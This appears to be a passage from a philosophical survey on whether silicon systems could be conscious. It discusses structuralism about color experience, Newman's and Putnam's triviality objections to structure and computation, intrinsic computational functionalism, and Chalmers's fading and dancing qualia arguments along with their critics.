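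That answer works for sounds and warmth, but not for a complete set of unfamiliar qualities that stood in all the same relations as ours. Structuralists must say that such a set is impossible, because nothing would make its members differ from ours. Their critics find it conceivable, and no similarity judgment could show which side is right.

Chalmers also argues that although experiences have a structure, their similarities are similarities in how things look or feel, which one could not deduce from the formal relations in a physical description. Mary could memorize every distance in the table without learning what the distances are between. Kleiner suggests, however, that if structure is enough to identify an experience, Mary might be able to use her neuroscience to recreate the structure of red in her own experience before seeing anything red.

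If structuralism is true, it could help Chalmers argue against inverted qualia. Robot makes the same similarity judgments as Dave, so if Robot has experiences that match its judgments, it sees red where Dave does. This would support the step that Chalmers defends with the dancing qualia argument. But it wouldn't show that Robot has any experiences, since a zombie would make the same judgments.

### How researchers build the maps

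A color space can rule out Invert only if its unevenness is a feature of experience rather than a product of how the space was constructed. Kleiner thinks existing methods mix the two.

The philosopher Austen Clark starts by asking people which colors they can tell apart, and which of two colors is more like a third. Their answers rank pairs of colors by similarity, and Clark then places the colors in an ordinary geometric space whose distances fit that ranking. But the ranking doesn't determine the distances. If orange is more like red than green is, orange and green could be 1 and 2 units from red, or 1 and 50. The space also contains infinitely many points that don't correspond to any color people judged. Kleiner can find no reason for placing the colors in such a space except mathematical convenience.

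David Rosenthal's method relies on just noticeable differences. An experimenter gradually varies a color until a person notices a change, and the distance between two colors is the smallest number of these steps between them. The result depends on what the experimenter counts as a gradual change in the stimulus. Kleiner adds that people don't experience two colors as being a certain number of steps apart.

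Kleiner and Tim Ludwig propose a stricter rule, under which a structure belongs to experience only if some feature of experience stays the same whenever a shift from one experience to another preserves the structure, and changes whenever the shift doesn't.

Kleiner also warns against assuming that the structure of experience must match some structure in the brain. The code of a computer game determines what appears on the screen, but nothing in the code resembles the layout of the scene. If a theorist knows only one of the two structures, they can always define the other so that it matches, and even a real match wouldn't explain why the experience has its structure. Using a mathematical map doesn't commit anyone to structuralism, since dualists and idealists can use the same maps and hold that the points on them have qualities of their own.

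### Matching colors without labels

Researchers can compare two people's color spaces by pairing one person's red with the other's red, green with green, and so on, and then checking how well the distances between colors agree. This assumes the pairing in advance. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* instead uses Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which finds the pairing from the distances within each set.

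Suppose one person's colors are A, B and C, with distances of 1 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 3 between A and C. Another person's colors are X, Y and Z, with distances of 3 between X and Y, 1 between Y and Z, and 2 between X and Z. If you pair A with Y, B with Z and C with X, all three distances match. If you pair them in alphabetical order, the distances differ by 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 6. The method searches for the pairing with the smallest total, and it can also match one color partly to several others. Researchers can then check how often it paired a color with the same color for the other person.

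In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita and colleagues used this method to compare people's color similarities with those of large language models. Only 7.53 percent of the colors matched correctly between people with typical color vision and those with atypical color vision, and 1.08 percent between people with atypical color vision and GPT-4. These percentages fit a set of 93 colors, with seven correct matches in the first comparison and one in the second.

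When Kawakita and colleagues paired the colors in advance, the same comparisons gave fairly high correlations, 0.57 between the two groups of people and 0.67 between the atypical group and GPT-4. They think red-green color deficiency causes subtle structural differences that the correlations don't detect but that keep the method from finding the right pairs.

A high matching rate would be evidence against some inversions. On the even circle, eight pairings fit equally well, so the method couldn't identify the right one. On the uneven circle, it would pair Invert's strawberry with other people's lime. If it paired strawberry with strawberry instead, that would count against a swap of red and green.

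But it wouldn't show that the two people's colors had the same quality, because different qualities could have the same distances between them. It also wouldn't show that both had experiences. The title of the study by Kawakita and colleagues reports correspondences between humans and language models, and a model could learn color similarities from text written by sighted people. A structuralist can reply that quality depends on relations between experiences, not just on relations between answers. This reply is reasonable, but it means researchers need some other reason to think a system has experiences before they can use its answers to map them.

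### A possible real inversion

People with pseudonormal vision, whose red and green cone pigments are swapped, may be real examples of Invert. In *Pseudonormal Vision*, Nida-Rümelin uses the condition to answer philosophers who consider an undetectable swap of color experiences incoherent. She suspects that many of them fear that accepting the possibility would lead to skepticism about other minds. She cites Piantanida's 1974 estimate that about 14 in 10,000 males have the condition.

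That figure is a prediction from theories about how color vision deficiencies arise and how people inherit them. Ross (1999), in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, points out that Nida-Rümelin's argument also depends on vision scientists' description of the condition as a spectrum inversion. Ross accepts that someone could have swapped pigments but says nobody knows whether anyone does.

Even if someone did, their colors might not be inverted. The untested assumptions that Block mentioned to Carroll concern how the cones connect to later stages of vision, where the brain contrasts red with green. If these connections do not depend on which pigment a cone contains, swapping the pigments would reverse the signals. But if the connections develop in response to the signals, they might correct for the swap, and strawberries would still look red.

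If color experience is uneven, pseudonormal people should judge some similarities differently from everyone else, as Invert does in the table. Block expects their color vision to differ from normal in many ways, but color vision already varies so much that the differences might not stand out. For example, the lens of the eye yellows with age. Block has had one lens replaced because of a cataract, and he can tell the difference between his two eyes.

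## What makes it true that a system has a given structure

Structuralists and their critics disagree about whether structure settles what red looks like, but both assume that some systems have a given structure and others don't. Checking whether a system has one requires choosing how to divide it into parts and label their states. For the relay device described earlier, you treat the relays as its parts, call a closed switch "on", and compare what happens with the table. You could instead treat the copper atoms as its parts, or call something else "on". If every way of dividing and labeling a system were acceptable, a rock could have the organization of a brain, and a complete structural account of consciousness would imply that the rock has a person's experiences.

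A complete structural account of consciousness needs a rule for when a physical system has the relevant structure. If that rule had to mention materials, the account would have to name its substrate.

### Newman's objection to Russell

Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Max Newman replied that this leaves almost nothing to know.

*Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (Newman 1928) begins by defining sameness of structure. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, suppose A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A, but the other two pairs are strangers. If you draw a dot for each person and a line between acquaintances, you get a ring. The people and the dots have the same structure,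 although knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line.

The objection then goes as follows:

1. Someone who knows only the world's structure knows that its parts stand in some relation with a certain pattern, but not which relation it is.
2. On Russell's definition, any set of pairs counts as a relation between two things, including one that somebody simply lists.
3. Given a pattern and the right number of things, it is always possible to list pairs that form that pattern.
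4. The claim that the world has a certain structure is therefore true of any collection of the right size, and it tells us nothing except that size.

A cup, a key, a shoe and a candle have the same structure as Newman's four acquaintances, because the pairs cup–key, key–shoe, shoe–candle and candle–cup form a ring. They also have the structure of a star, formed by the pairs cup–key, cup–shoe and cup–candle. Four things make six pairs, and a list of pairs can include or omit each one, so there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 possible lists. If you ignore which object is which, the lists form 11 different patterns. Any four things have all 11, so you learn nothing about them by hearing that some relation arranges them in a ring.

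Newman calls a relation fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, as with a list. Excluding such relations doesn't solve the problem, because real ones are easy to find too. He names four events a, α, β and γ, and looks for a relation that puts a at the center of a star. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" does this, and it is trivial but not fictitious. Russell would have to say that the world's structure comes from an important relation, but we can't tell which relations are important if we know only the patterns of relations.

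Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as two events being next to each other in space and time. Russell answered that we are directly acquainted with certain spatial and temporal relations. Landini (2018) disputes the wording of Russell's letter to Newman, arguing in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the printed text is missing a crucial "not".

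Theories of consciousness can run into the same problem. Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, argues that saying experience has a certain structure is empty if it means only that its qualities stand in some relation with that pattern. We can explain to other people which relation we mean, such as how alike two shades of red look, but not to a system that doesn't share our language. Kleiner objects that integrated information theory calculates a structure for every system without interpreting that structure in terms of experience. Grasso and colleagues try to provide part of that interpretation in their work on visual space.

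Kleiner and Ludwig's stricter rule for mapping experience avoids the problem by requiring an actual feature of experience to go with each relation. But the rule identifies a structure only by the shifts that preserve it, so, as Kleiner acknowledges, it can't distinguish between structures that have no symmetries, like the uneven color circle. It is therefore least informative about the kind of structure that structuralists need.

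Functional organization seems safer because it specifies the relation between the parts. They have to cause changes in one another, and a cup doesn't cause a key to do anything. But a functional description leaves open what the states of the parts are, and Hilary Putnam based a similar objection on this.

### A rock that runs a traffic light

A finite automaton without inputs is a list of states and a rule for which state follows each one. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every such automaton. Chalmers reconstructs the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

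Consider a simple program for a traffic light, which goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Now watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Call the range of states it passes through in the first minute s1, the range in the second minute s2, and so on. You can then match them with the program:

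| Minute starting at | State of the rock | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | Red |
| 12:01 | s2 | Green |
| 12:02 | s3 | Yellow |
| 12:03 | s4 | Red |
| 12:04 | s5 | Green |
| 12:05 | s6 | Yellow |
| 12:06 | s7 | Red |

"Red" now means being in s1, s4 or s7. During these seven minutes, green follows red, yellow follows green, and red follows yellow. Putnam's own example alternates between two states, but the method works for any program. With enough time intervals, the rock could go through the states of a program that describes a brain. Anyone who thinks that running such a program is enough for experience would have to say that the rock has experiences.

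Chalmers objects that the rock doesn't have to behave as the program requires. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have entered a state that isn't in the table at all, whereas a traffic light would still have turned green. Putnam argued that a perfect calculator could predict the rock's next state from its present one, but the calculation also uses the outside conditions during the next minute, including the cloud, which aren't part of the rock's present state. Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s1, s4 or s7" isn't a natural state, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support that objection.

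The rock also lacks any part of the program that it doesn't run. Suppose the program has a fault mode that alternates between "flash" and "dark". A real traffic light that started in normal mode would have alternated between these if it had started in fault mode. Putnam's method doesn't assign any states of the rock to "flash" and "dark", or make it true that one would lead to the other. It matches the rock to a single run of the program, much as the three bulbs on a timer matched a single run of the relay device.

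### A clock, a dial and separate parts

Chalmers then shows how to get around his own objections. Suppose a system contains a clock, which moves reliably through a long series of positions, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. When the dial is at 1, we read the clock's positions as red, green, yellow, red and so on. When it is at 2, we read the same positions as flash, dark, flash, dark. Because the clock is reliable, the right state follows even if the weather changes, and if the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone from flash to dark. Chalmers proves that any system with a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton without inputs. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial.

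Chalmers requires more than reliable transitions between overall states. The organizations that matter to the mind have several components, each with its own states. He calls an automaton like this a combinatorial-state automaton. Logos con carne's *Causal Topology* (2019) quotes him as saying that for every finite automaton of this kind, there is an ordinary finite automaton with the same inputs and outputs. Dividing the state into components therefore adds no computing power, but it restricts which physical systems count as having the organization.

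On Chalmers's account, each component must correspond to a distinct part of the system, such as a separate region of space. The parts must also affect one another as the rules specify, both in the states they enter and in all those they could have entered.

The three-part relay device meets these conditions. If an engineer holds B open and leaves A alone, C stays off, which matches the table. A clock does not meet them if A, B and C are each defined as being on at different positions of its hand. All three "parts" are then the same hand, and nobody could change B without moving A and C as well.

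These conditions also answer Newman's objection, because they require a specific relation, causal influence, to hold between separate things. They rely on physical facts about space and causes, and critics of Chalmers ask whether anything distinctively computational is left.

### Piper's dilemma

Piper (2011) argues in *The "Human Mental State Multiple Realizability in Silicon Thesis" is False* that Chalmers faces a dilemma about how much a system's physical details matter. An abstract description has no causal powers, just as a blueprint of a faucet doesn't supply water. Chalmers agrees that a program must run on something physical to produce a mind. But if the physical details are crucial, Piper argues, the theory is just physicalism with the word "computational" added, and silicon may have the wrong details. If the details hardly matter, very strange systems would be conscious.

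To illustrate the second possibility, Piper imagines slips of paper spread over 1,000 square kilometers, connected by strings in the pattern of a conscious brain's neurons and powered by the wind. Piper finds it implausible that this network would be conscious. But a gust that moved the slips regardless of what their neighbors were doing would break the rules the network has to follow, so very few networks of paper and string would meet Chalmers's conditions. If one did, it would be like Block's population of China, which Chalmers already accepts would be conscious.

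Piper's point about speed is harder to dismiss. An abacus and a supercomputer can carry out the same computation, but a slow enough machine couldn't keep up with a piece of music or a film. People hear the notes A, C and E as a chord only when they come close together. Chalmers could reply that the slow machine might have the same experience if the music slowed down too. Even if absolute speed matters, a structural account can include it, as an account of timekeeping must. Relays and valves can run at the same speed, so specifying a speed doesn't specify a material.

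The label "computational" also has content, contrary to the charge that it is empty, because it distinguishes between views that both require physical causes. A physicalist who identifies experience with a state of neural tissue expects the experience to disappear when chips replace the tissue, while Chalmers expects it to stay the same.

Piper also gives a general argument that computation can't be enough for consciousness, because consciousness depends on a particular medium and computation doesn't. Chalmers denies that consciousness depends on its medium, but Piper defends the claim by citing evidence that human consciousness depends on very specific physical properties of the brain. Like the evidence Cao discusses, this leaves open whether those properties matter only because of what they do.

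Piper also objects that, contrary to what Chalmers says, an airplane's organization does change when it is on the ground, because the air no longer flows around it in the same way. Both are right, because Chalmers counts only the plane as the system and Piper includes the air. Whether a change preserves a system's organization therefore depends on what counts as part of the system.

Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, argues that physics doesn't settle where an algorithm's boundary lies. For example, a laptop might display a math problem, and a robot might read the screen, solve the problem and speak the answer to a blind user. You could say the laptop's algorithm ends at the screen, or that a single algorithm runs through to the spoken answer. Percy thinks it is also arbitrary which features count as inputs and outputs, and what their states mean.

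Whether you are in pain can't depend on how somebody else chooses to describe your brain, even though we can describe a laptop in whichever way is useful. Percy argues that current computational theories of consciousness all have trouble keeping three attractive features: that the computation makes a causal difference, that any suitable material will do, and that only a modest share of physical systems are conscious. He suggests that more complex algorithms might avoid this problem.

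### Structure that interventions reveal

The two papers by Kanai and Ma, both from June 2026, try to make computation independent of an observer. Their view, intrinsic computational functionalism, is that if consciousness is computational, it depends on an organization that a system has whatever anyone calls its states. Ma and Kanai set two conditions for such an organization:

1. Renaming the parts or states makes no difference to whether the system has it. A triangle keeps its angles when someone rotates the axes of the graph it is drawn on, but which side of a coin counts as heads is just a convention.
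2. The system's variables constrain one another, and interfering with them has characteristic effects.

A strip made of two metals bends when it warms up, whatever anyone calls it, and it responds reliably to interference. But in a simple description it has only one variable, so it doesn't meet the second condition.

Ma and Kanai's main example is a Hopfield network, whose nodes influence one another until they settle into a stored pattern. In a version with three switches, the switches take turns, and each one copies the other two if they agree and otherwise stays as it is. The network is stable when all three are on or all three are off. If all are on and you turn one off, it comes back on at its next turn. If you turn two off instead, the third turns off at its next turn, and all three stay off.

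Interfering with a lookup table that gave the same outputs wouldn't cause this kind of correction and switching. Ma and Kanai don't think a Hopfield network is a plausible candidate for consciousness, since their conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

In the companion paper, Kanai and Ma distinguish four relations between a machine and a brain or computation:

- A machine **simulates** a brain if an observer interprets the machine's states as standing for the brain's.
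- It **implements** a computation if its states follow the right transitions for all relevant inputs and disturbances.
- It **intrinsically realizes** the computation if, in addition, each group of physical states that counts as one computational state makes a real difference to how the machine behaves.
- It **duplicates** a brain if it also has the same physical constitution at the relevant level.

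The clock and dial implement the traffic-light program in this sense. But nothing in the clock groups positions 1, 4 and 7 together, so the state "red" belongs to the observer's code and the clock doesn't intrinsically realize the program. Kanai and Ma can therefore exclude the clock without requiring separate regions of space. They also don't require duplication, so a machine can realize a brain's organization without sharing any of its materials.

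Ma and Kanai concede that a scientist still has to choose a system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to consider. They argue that these choices, unlike labels, can be wrong. If you divide a brain into the wrong parts, your interventions won't have the effects you predict. This helps answer Percy, but it doesn't solve the problem of grain. Interventions might support both a description of the brain in terms of cells and one in terms of larger regions, and Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different measures of a system's dynamics may favor different grains.

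### Does computation need a mapmaker?

Lerchner (2026) argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computation doesn't belong to a physical system in its own right. On this view, physics provides only continuous processes, and a conscious agent has to divide them into a finite set of meaningful states before there is any computation. Lerchner concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and so can't produce it. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but the paper doesn't represent the company's views (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

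Lerchner gives the example of a changing voltage that represents Beethoven's Fifth Symphony under one code, the same music backward and upside down under another, and stock prices under a third. Nothing about the voltage makes one reading correct.

Ma and Kanai accept that people assign meanings to physical states, as when someone decides to call a high voltage "1". But they point out that a single changing voltage is like one run of a program, whereas a mechanism also determines what would happen in other circumstances. A high voltage opens or closes a transistor's gate whatever anyone calls it. Lerchner anticipates this reply and argues that even calling something a "readout" or a "hidden state" involves a mapmaker's labels. Ma and Kanai answer that changing only the labels leaves the predicted result of every intervention the same, whereas dividing the mechanism differently may change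 the predictions and make them wrong.

Ma and Kanai have the stronger argument here. People invented the word "relay", but current would still reach C only through switches in A and B if there were no people. Lerchner is right that nothing in the circuit makes the lamp mean "two signals in a row". That would matter if experience depended on such meanings, but organizational invariance doesn't require it to.

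The two sides are also closer than they look. Lerchner doesn't think consciousness has to be biological, and says that if an artificial system were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution. The causal organization that interests Ma and Kanai is a physical feature of a system. They could still disagree about whether a system with the same causal organization but made of a different material would have the same experiences, but the argument about labels doesn't settle that.

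### Mechanisms that compute

Mechanistic accounts of computation try to explain what makes something a computer without relying on what its states mean. On these accounts, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process certain states according to a rule. Miłkowski (2018) explains in *Morphological Computation* that a state might be a voltage or a hole in a punched card, as long as the mechanism responds differently to different states. Each state also has to cause the next, which rules out arbitrary mappings like Putnam's. Planets don't compute their orbits on these accounts, because computing isn't their function.

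However, appealing to functions can bring an observer back in. Miłkowski describes one account on which a theorist assigns functions when explaining a system, and others on which functions depend on a design or an organism's goals. If experience depended on a function that only a theorist's explanation assigned, Percy's problem would return. On the other accounts, the patient's chips would have the right functions, since engineers designed them to do the neurons' jobs and they help keep the patient alive.

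Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, defend the mechanistic account against stricter conditions proposed by the philosopher Shiller. Shiller suggests that a system might count as implementing a computation only if:

- its parts and states have a fairly direct relationship to the underlying physics;
- its parts play their roles because of their own causal powers;
- its parts persist over time instead of constantly giving way to others.

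Dung and Kersten agree that ordinary computers don't meet these conditions. But if the conditions apply to all computation, laptops don't compute, which is absurd. If they apply only to the computations behind consciousness, someone has to explain why those computations are special. Dung and Kersten compare treating them as special to saying that wooden parts and concrete parts must meet different conditions to make up a house.

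The comparison works against someone who already accepts that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Someone who doubts this can instead treat Shiller's conditions as a theory of consciousness that, like integrated information theory, requires more than the right program. Dung and Kersten allow for that but think such a person should give up the computational view.

One of Shiller's own cases also doesn't require such strict conditions. He imagines an enormous brain whose neurons seem to fire arbitrarily, and a spreadsheet of rules that reinterpret their states to match a human brain's activity. Kanai and Ma can already deny that this brain has a human brain's organization, because the matching states belong to the spreadsheet, which has no effect on the neurons.

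An account of experience can therefore require real causal facts about a system without naming what the system is made of. A system built from relays and one built from valves can both have separate parts that affect one another in the right way and at the right speed. Two silicon machines can differ in this respect if one has a separate circuit for each neuron and the other calculates all the neurons' states with a single processor. If experience is like freezing, as Block suspects, the account must also specify a physical process, but it still might not have to name a material.

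## Could someone fail to notice their experience fading?

Even if the chips have the brain's organization in whatever sense matters, Chalmers needs a premise about self-knowledge to show that the patient's experience survives. He thinks a rational person who is paying attention can't be badly wrong about what they are experiencing. Joe, whose experience has supposedly dimmed halfway through the operation, would be wrong about nearly all of it. Dave would fail to notice his experience of an apple changing from red to blue while he stared at it. Some critics think people could make such mistakes, and others argue that experience could disappear without anyone making one.

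### A belief with nowhere to go

Searle's patient knows that everything is going dark but can't say so, and therefore isn't mistaken. If this could happen, experience could fade without the errors that Chalmers finds implausible.

Chalmers objected that nothing in the brain could support this knowledge, since every process in it continues as before. It might be just about believable that silicon would change a few experiences of red into experiences of blue. But if the same pattern of activity were delight in neurons and despair in silicon, the rule connecting brains with thoughts would be arbitrary.

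Searle could reject this reply's premise that the same organization always carries the same beliefs, since he thinks mental states are about things only because of the brain's causal powers. But if silicon lacks those powers, the patient should lose beliefs as the neurons are replaced. Searle's view doesn't explain why the patient would gain a new and accurate belief about going blind. In his story, the patient still knows what they are experiencing, but their thoughts are no longer connected to anything the brain does.

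### Patients who deny a disability

Other critics accept that Joe is mistaken but deny that this is a serious problem. In Anton syndrome, blind people don't realize that they are blind. Mogensen thinks Chalmers has to explain why it should be much harder to accept that Joe could go blind without noticing.

Chalmers answered that these patients' reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. His answer requires errors about experience to come with wider problems in a person's thinking. Block (2023), in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, doubts that they have to.

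Block's main example is a condition in which people paralyzed on one side of the body deny the paralysis. When a doctor asks them to raise the paralyzed arm, they say they are moving it, although they can see that it is still. Block cites research suggesting that hallucination is probably not the cause, so they may experience the arm as still while insisting that it is moving.

In the many videos Block has watched, nobody asked a patient whether they were having the experience of moving the arm, so the patients may be wrong only about their arms, not about their experience. They also have wider problems, such as falling over when they try to walk on a leg they don't know is paralyzed. Block accepts that this makes them irrational in Chalmers's sense, but he points out that rationality mainly involves reasoning, evaluating and deciding, and that all of these could work well in someone whose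 thinking had lost touch with their experience. The patients show that people can badly misjudge their own bodies, but not that this could happen in a brain that functions exactly as a healthy one does.

### What counts as a malfunction

Block's complaint that Chalmers begs the question relies on an ambiguity in what counts as a malfunction. Seeing pink normally lets you judge that you are seeing pink. Joe sees pink but judges that he is seeing bright red, so by this standard something has gone wrong. But if we describe the normal effects of Joe's states without mentioning how they feel, every state has the effects it should. Block can't find a neutral reason to prefer the description that leaves feelings out.

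Chalmers could instead list the conditions that make people unreliable about their experience, such as distraction and self-deception, and point out that Joe has none of them. Block asks why having chips in place of neurons shouldn't be on the list. A list based on everyday life couldn't include it, because nobody has had the operation. Block thinks we can find out what belongs on the list only by studying how experience produces judgments.

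Block illustrates this with a theory he doesn't take seriously, Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. On this theory, Joe's experience would probably be deficient because his chips have no microtubules, though he would talk as he did before. Block doesn't think anyone could refute a theory of this kind by imagining Joe. Its supporters can say that our reports are accurate because microtubules help cause them, and that Joe's are inaccurate because something else causes them. Block says the same about his own guess that experience depends on electrochemical signals.

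He admits that errors as large as Joe's are unprecedented in ordinary life, but he thinks they are possible. If the world had sprung into existence a moment ago, a text message saying that you had just run out of milk would mislead you about the past in a similar way. Chalmers makes nearly the same comparison, but he uses it to argue that we should take dancing qualia no more seriously than the idea that the world began five minutes ago.

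A world that began with a full set of false records would be an inexplicable coincidence, but Joe's mistake has an explanation if Block is right about what made his reports accurate, because a surgeon has removed it. Someone who already finds Block's view plausible therefore has little reason to be surprised by Joe. Rejecting Chalmers's premise still has a drawback, since Block has to say that rational people are reliable about their experience only if they have the right sort of brain. We could then learn little from their sincere reports about minds that work by other mechanisms.

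Block also discusses a puzzle raised by Michael Tye, who defends a similar replacement argument. If Robot felt nothing, its word "pain" would refer to a state without any feeling, so a new concept must have replaced the old one during the operation. Tye finds this unlike any ordinary way of acquiring a concept. Block replies that a concept of an experience may contain a sample of that experience, so the concept changes when the sample does. If Joe's concept of bright red contains a sample of the pink he now sees, he may be right when he says that he is seeing what he calls bright red. Block sets aside the possibility that Joe's words have changed meaning, but Block's own account of concepts makes it hard to rule out.

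### Changing colors and remembered colors

To notice that the apple has turned blue, Dave needs a way to compare it with how it looked before. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They accept that it would be very implausible for someone to experience dancing colors and report nothing, but they deny that anyone in the story has such an experience.

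Their patient, Bob, has a switch that connects either his own visual cortex or a silicon copy to the rest of his brain. They call the whole system CarboBob when the original cortex is in use and SiliBob when the copy is. By assumption, CarboBob sees the apple as red and SiliBob sees it as blue. So when a surgeon flips the switch, the experience after the flip differs from the one before, but it doesn't follow that SiliBob experiences a difference.

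Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that SiliBob wouldn't notice a change in its experience. When people remember seeing something, they reuse some of the mechanisms they used to see it, rather than retrieving a stored experience to compare with the present one. SiliBob has to use the silicon cortex for this, so it sees and remembers a blue apple, while CarboBob sees and remembers a red one. Since each one's memory matches what it sees, neither has any difference to report.

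This objection is consistent with Chalmers's premise about present experience, because both systems are right about the color they are seeing. It rejects the further assumption that an attentive person would notice a large change. But it implies a mistake about the past, since SiliBob misremembers the color that the person at the table saw a second earlier. Chalmers would probably think this still separates consciousness from cognition far too much.

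He might also deny that noticing a change always requires memory. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, lists features that may be essential to consciousness, one of which is that every experience spans a fraction of a second to a few seconds. If so, one experience might include both the red apple and the blue one. Van Heuveln and colleagues could answer that the circuit now in use would also produce the earlier part of that experience, and would make it blue.

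Van Heuveln and colleagues offer a second argument, in which each flip of the switch copies the entire brain in the other material and destroys the original at the same moment. The new silicon brain would be in the same state even if there had never been a carbon one, so the earlier red experience can't make it experience a change. This seems right, but Chalmers doesn't allow the switch to exchange more than about a quarter of the brain, because a larger exchange might create a new person. Van Heuveln and colleagues decline to say how many persons are involved, arguing that either the material or the organization could reasonably define an individual and that choosing one would beg the question.

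Even if they are right about the switch, the fading argument is unaffected, because Joe doesn't need to remember anything to be wrong about the pink in front of him.

Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, thinks Dave might notice something after all. If brains are partly random, two matching circuits that start in the same state will soon be in different states, though each still behaves as such a circuit might. Switching between them could then produce a mixture of signals that neither would produce alone. Aides compares this to a program that makes a slightly different video each time it runs. Viewers might find nothing wrong with either of two such videos but notice a problem at once if the frames alternated between them.

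This challenges Chalmers's claim that switching rules out even a lapse of attention, if the randomness builds up quickly enough to affect what Dave perceives. But a surgeon could produce the same flicker by switching between two circuits of living neurons. If Dave noticed it, he would be noticing that the circuits were out of sync, not that red had turned to blue, so his color experience could still switch back and forth without his knowing.

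### The chip test

Schwitzgebel argues that asking the patient can't help settle whether experience remains, because whatever causes the patient's report will cause the same report either way. Suppose you think there is a 30 percent chance that chips preserve experience. The patient is certain to say "I'm still conscious" whether or not they do, so after hearing the report, you should still think the chance is 30 percent.

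The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a test that relies on such reports. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2021) describes a procedure in which doctors temporarily suppress a small part of a person's brain and let a chip take over. The person then checks whether any experience is missing. If the person reports a loss, the doctors stop. Otherwise, they move on to the next part. Each part must be smaller than any region that a theory of consciousness treats as crucial, so that experience can't disappear all at once. If the whole brain becomes silicon and the person never notices a loss, Schneider takes this as good evidence that silicon can support consciousness.

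A failed test would be less informative, because the engineers might have made a bad chip. Schneider thinks only a long record of failures would justify blaming silicon. She also excludes chips designed to fake the signs of consciousness.

Only people who wouldn't believe what a patient with an all-silicon brain said about their own experience need the test. Udell and Schwitzgebel ask why these people should believe the same patient one step earlier. Some philosophers think that genuine introspection is always right about experience. If they doubt the all-silicon patient, they have to say that the patient isn't really introspecting, and they need a reason to think that someone with a 90 percent silicon brain is introspecting. Others think introspection can fail, and they need a reason to think it fails at the end of the procedure but not near the end.

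In a simplified picture of introspection, one part of the brain checks on experience by sending signals to other regions and reading the signals they return. Suppose engineers replace region B, which normally produces the feeling of thirst, with a chip that returns the same signals. The patient checks carefully and concludes that the thirst is still there. If the chip doesn't support experience, that conclusion is false, even though nobody has tricked the patient. Udell and Schwitzgebel don't think introspection is this simple, but they expect the same problem on more realistic accounts. Replacing the brain gradually doesn't prevent the error, since people sometimes fall into a mistake more easily in small steps than all at once.

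Schneider expects chips to differ from neurons at a fine scale, so her patients wouldn't be Chalmers's isomorphs. Some losses of experience might then affect what they say, so a successful test could be slight evidence that nothing had been lost. But the better the engineers copy the signals each region sends to the rest of the brain, the less a successful test would show. Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest a more modest use for gradual replacement. Supporters of integrated information theory, for example, could use it to check whether the chips preserve the internal structure their theory requires.

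This objection to testimony doesn't make introspection worthless. *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, argues that introspection should fail in the replacement case because the chips would perfectly imitate the signals it depends on. In another post that year, Schwitzgebel says that introspection can reliably detect an intense headache or a bright red shape near the center of view. Joe is wrong about almost exactly these experiences, so his mistake would be very different from ordinary uncertainty about the edge of awareness. However, the evidence that people are reliable about headaches comes from people with ordinary brains. A doubter can trust them but not Joe, and then can't use a patient's own word to find out whether the operation is safe.

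### Neither conscious nor unconscious

In the 2025 version of his argument, Mogensen grants Chalmers's premise about self-knowledge but rejects the assumption that experience must either vanish at a single step or become dimmer.

Mogensen accepts Chalmers's reply that the fading argument isn't a sorites, though he notes that Chalmers elsewhere finds it odd that adding one element to an unconscious system could make it conscious. Mogensen argues instead that vagueness allows a route from Dave to Robot that Chalmers didn't consider.

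On one view of vagueness, sentences about borderline cases are neither true nor false. If a man has lost some of his hair, for example, the sentence "he is bald" may fall into this truth-value gap. Mogensen applies this view to a biological theory on which Dave's experience of the game is a particular pattern of brain activity. The chips leave the pattern unchanged, but as they replace more neurons, it becomes less clear that the pattern is one of *brain* activity.

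He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle in which people gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle is on the pedestal, but it is clear that there isn't a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, halfway through the operation, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other experience. It is therefore indeterminate whether Joe is conscious at all. Joe certainly doesn't have a faded experience, because that would require a different pattern of brain activity.

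Degrees of truth explain how experience can still go gradually. Suppose there are 40 acceptable ways to make the word "brain" precise. The strictest allows up to 30 percent silicon, the next allows up to 31 percent, and so on up to 69 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the theory works:

| Share of silicon | Definitions on which the patient has Dave's experience | "The patient has Dave's experience" |
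|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 40 of 40 | True |
| 40 percent | 30 of 40 | Mostly true |
| 50 percent | 20 of 40 | Half true |
| 60 percent | 10 of 40 | Slightly true |
| 70 percent | 0 of 40 | False |

On each definition, a patient has either all of Dave's experience or none of it, never a dim version. It is also not simply true of any two neighbors that one has the experience and the next does not. For instance, only one of the 40 definitions puts the boundary between 50 and 51 percent.

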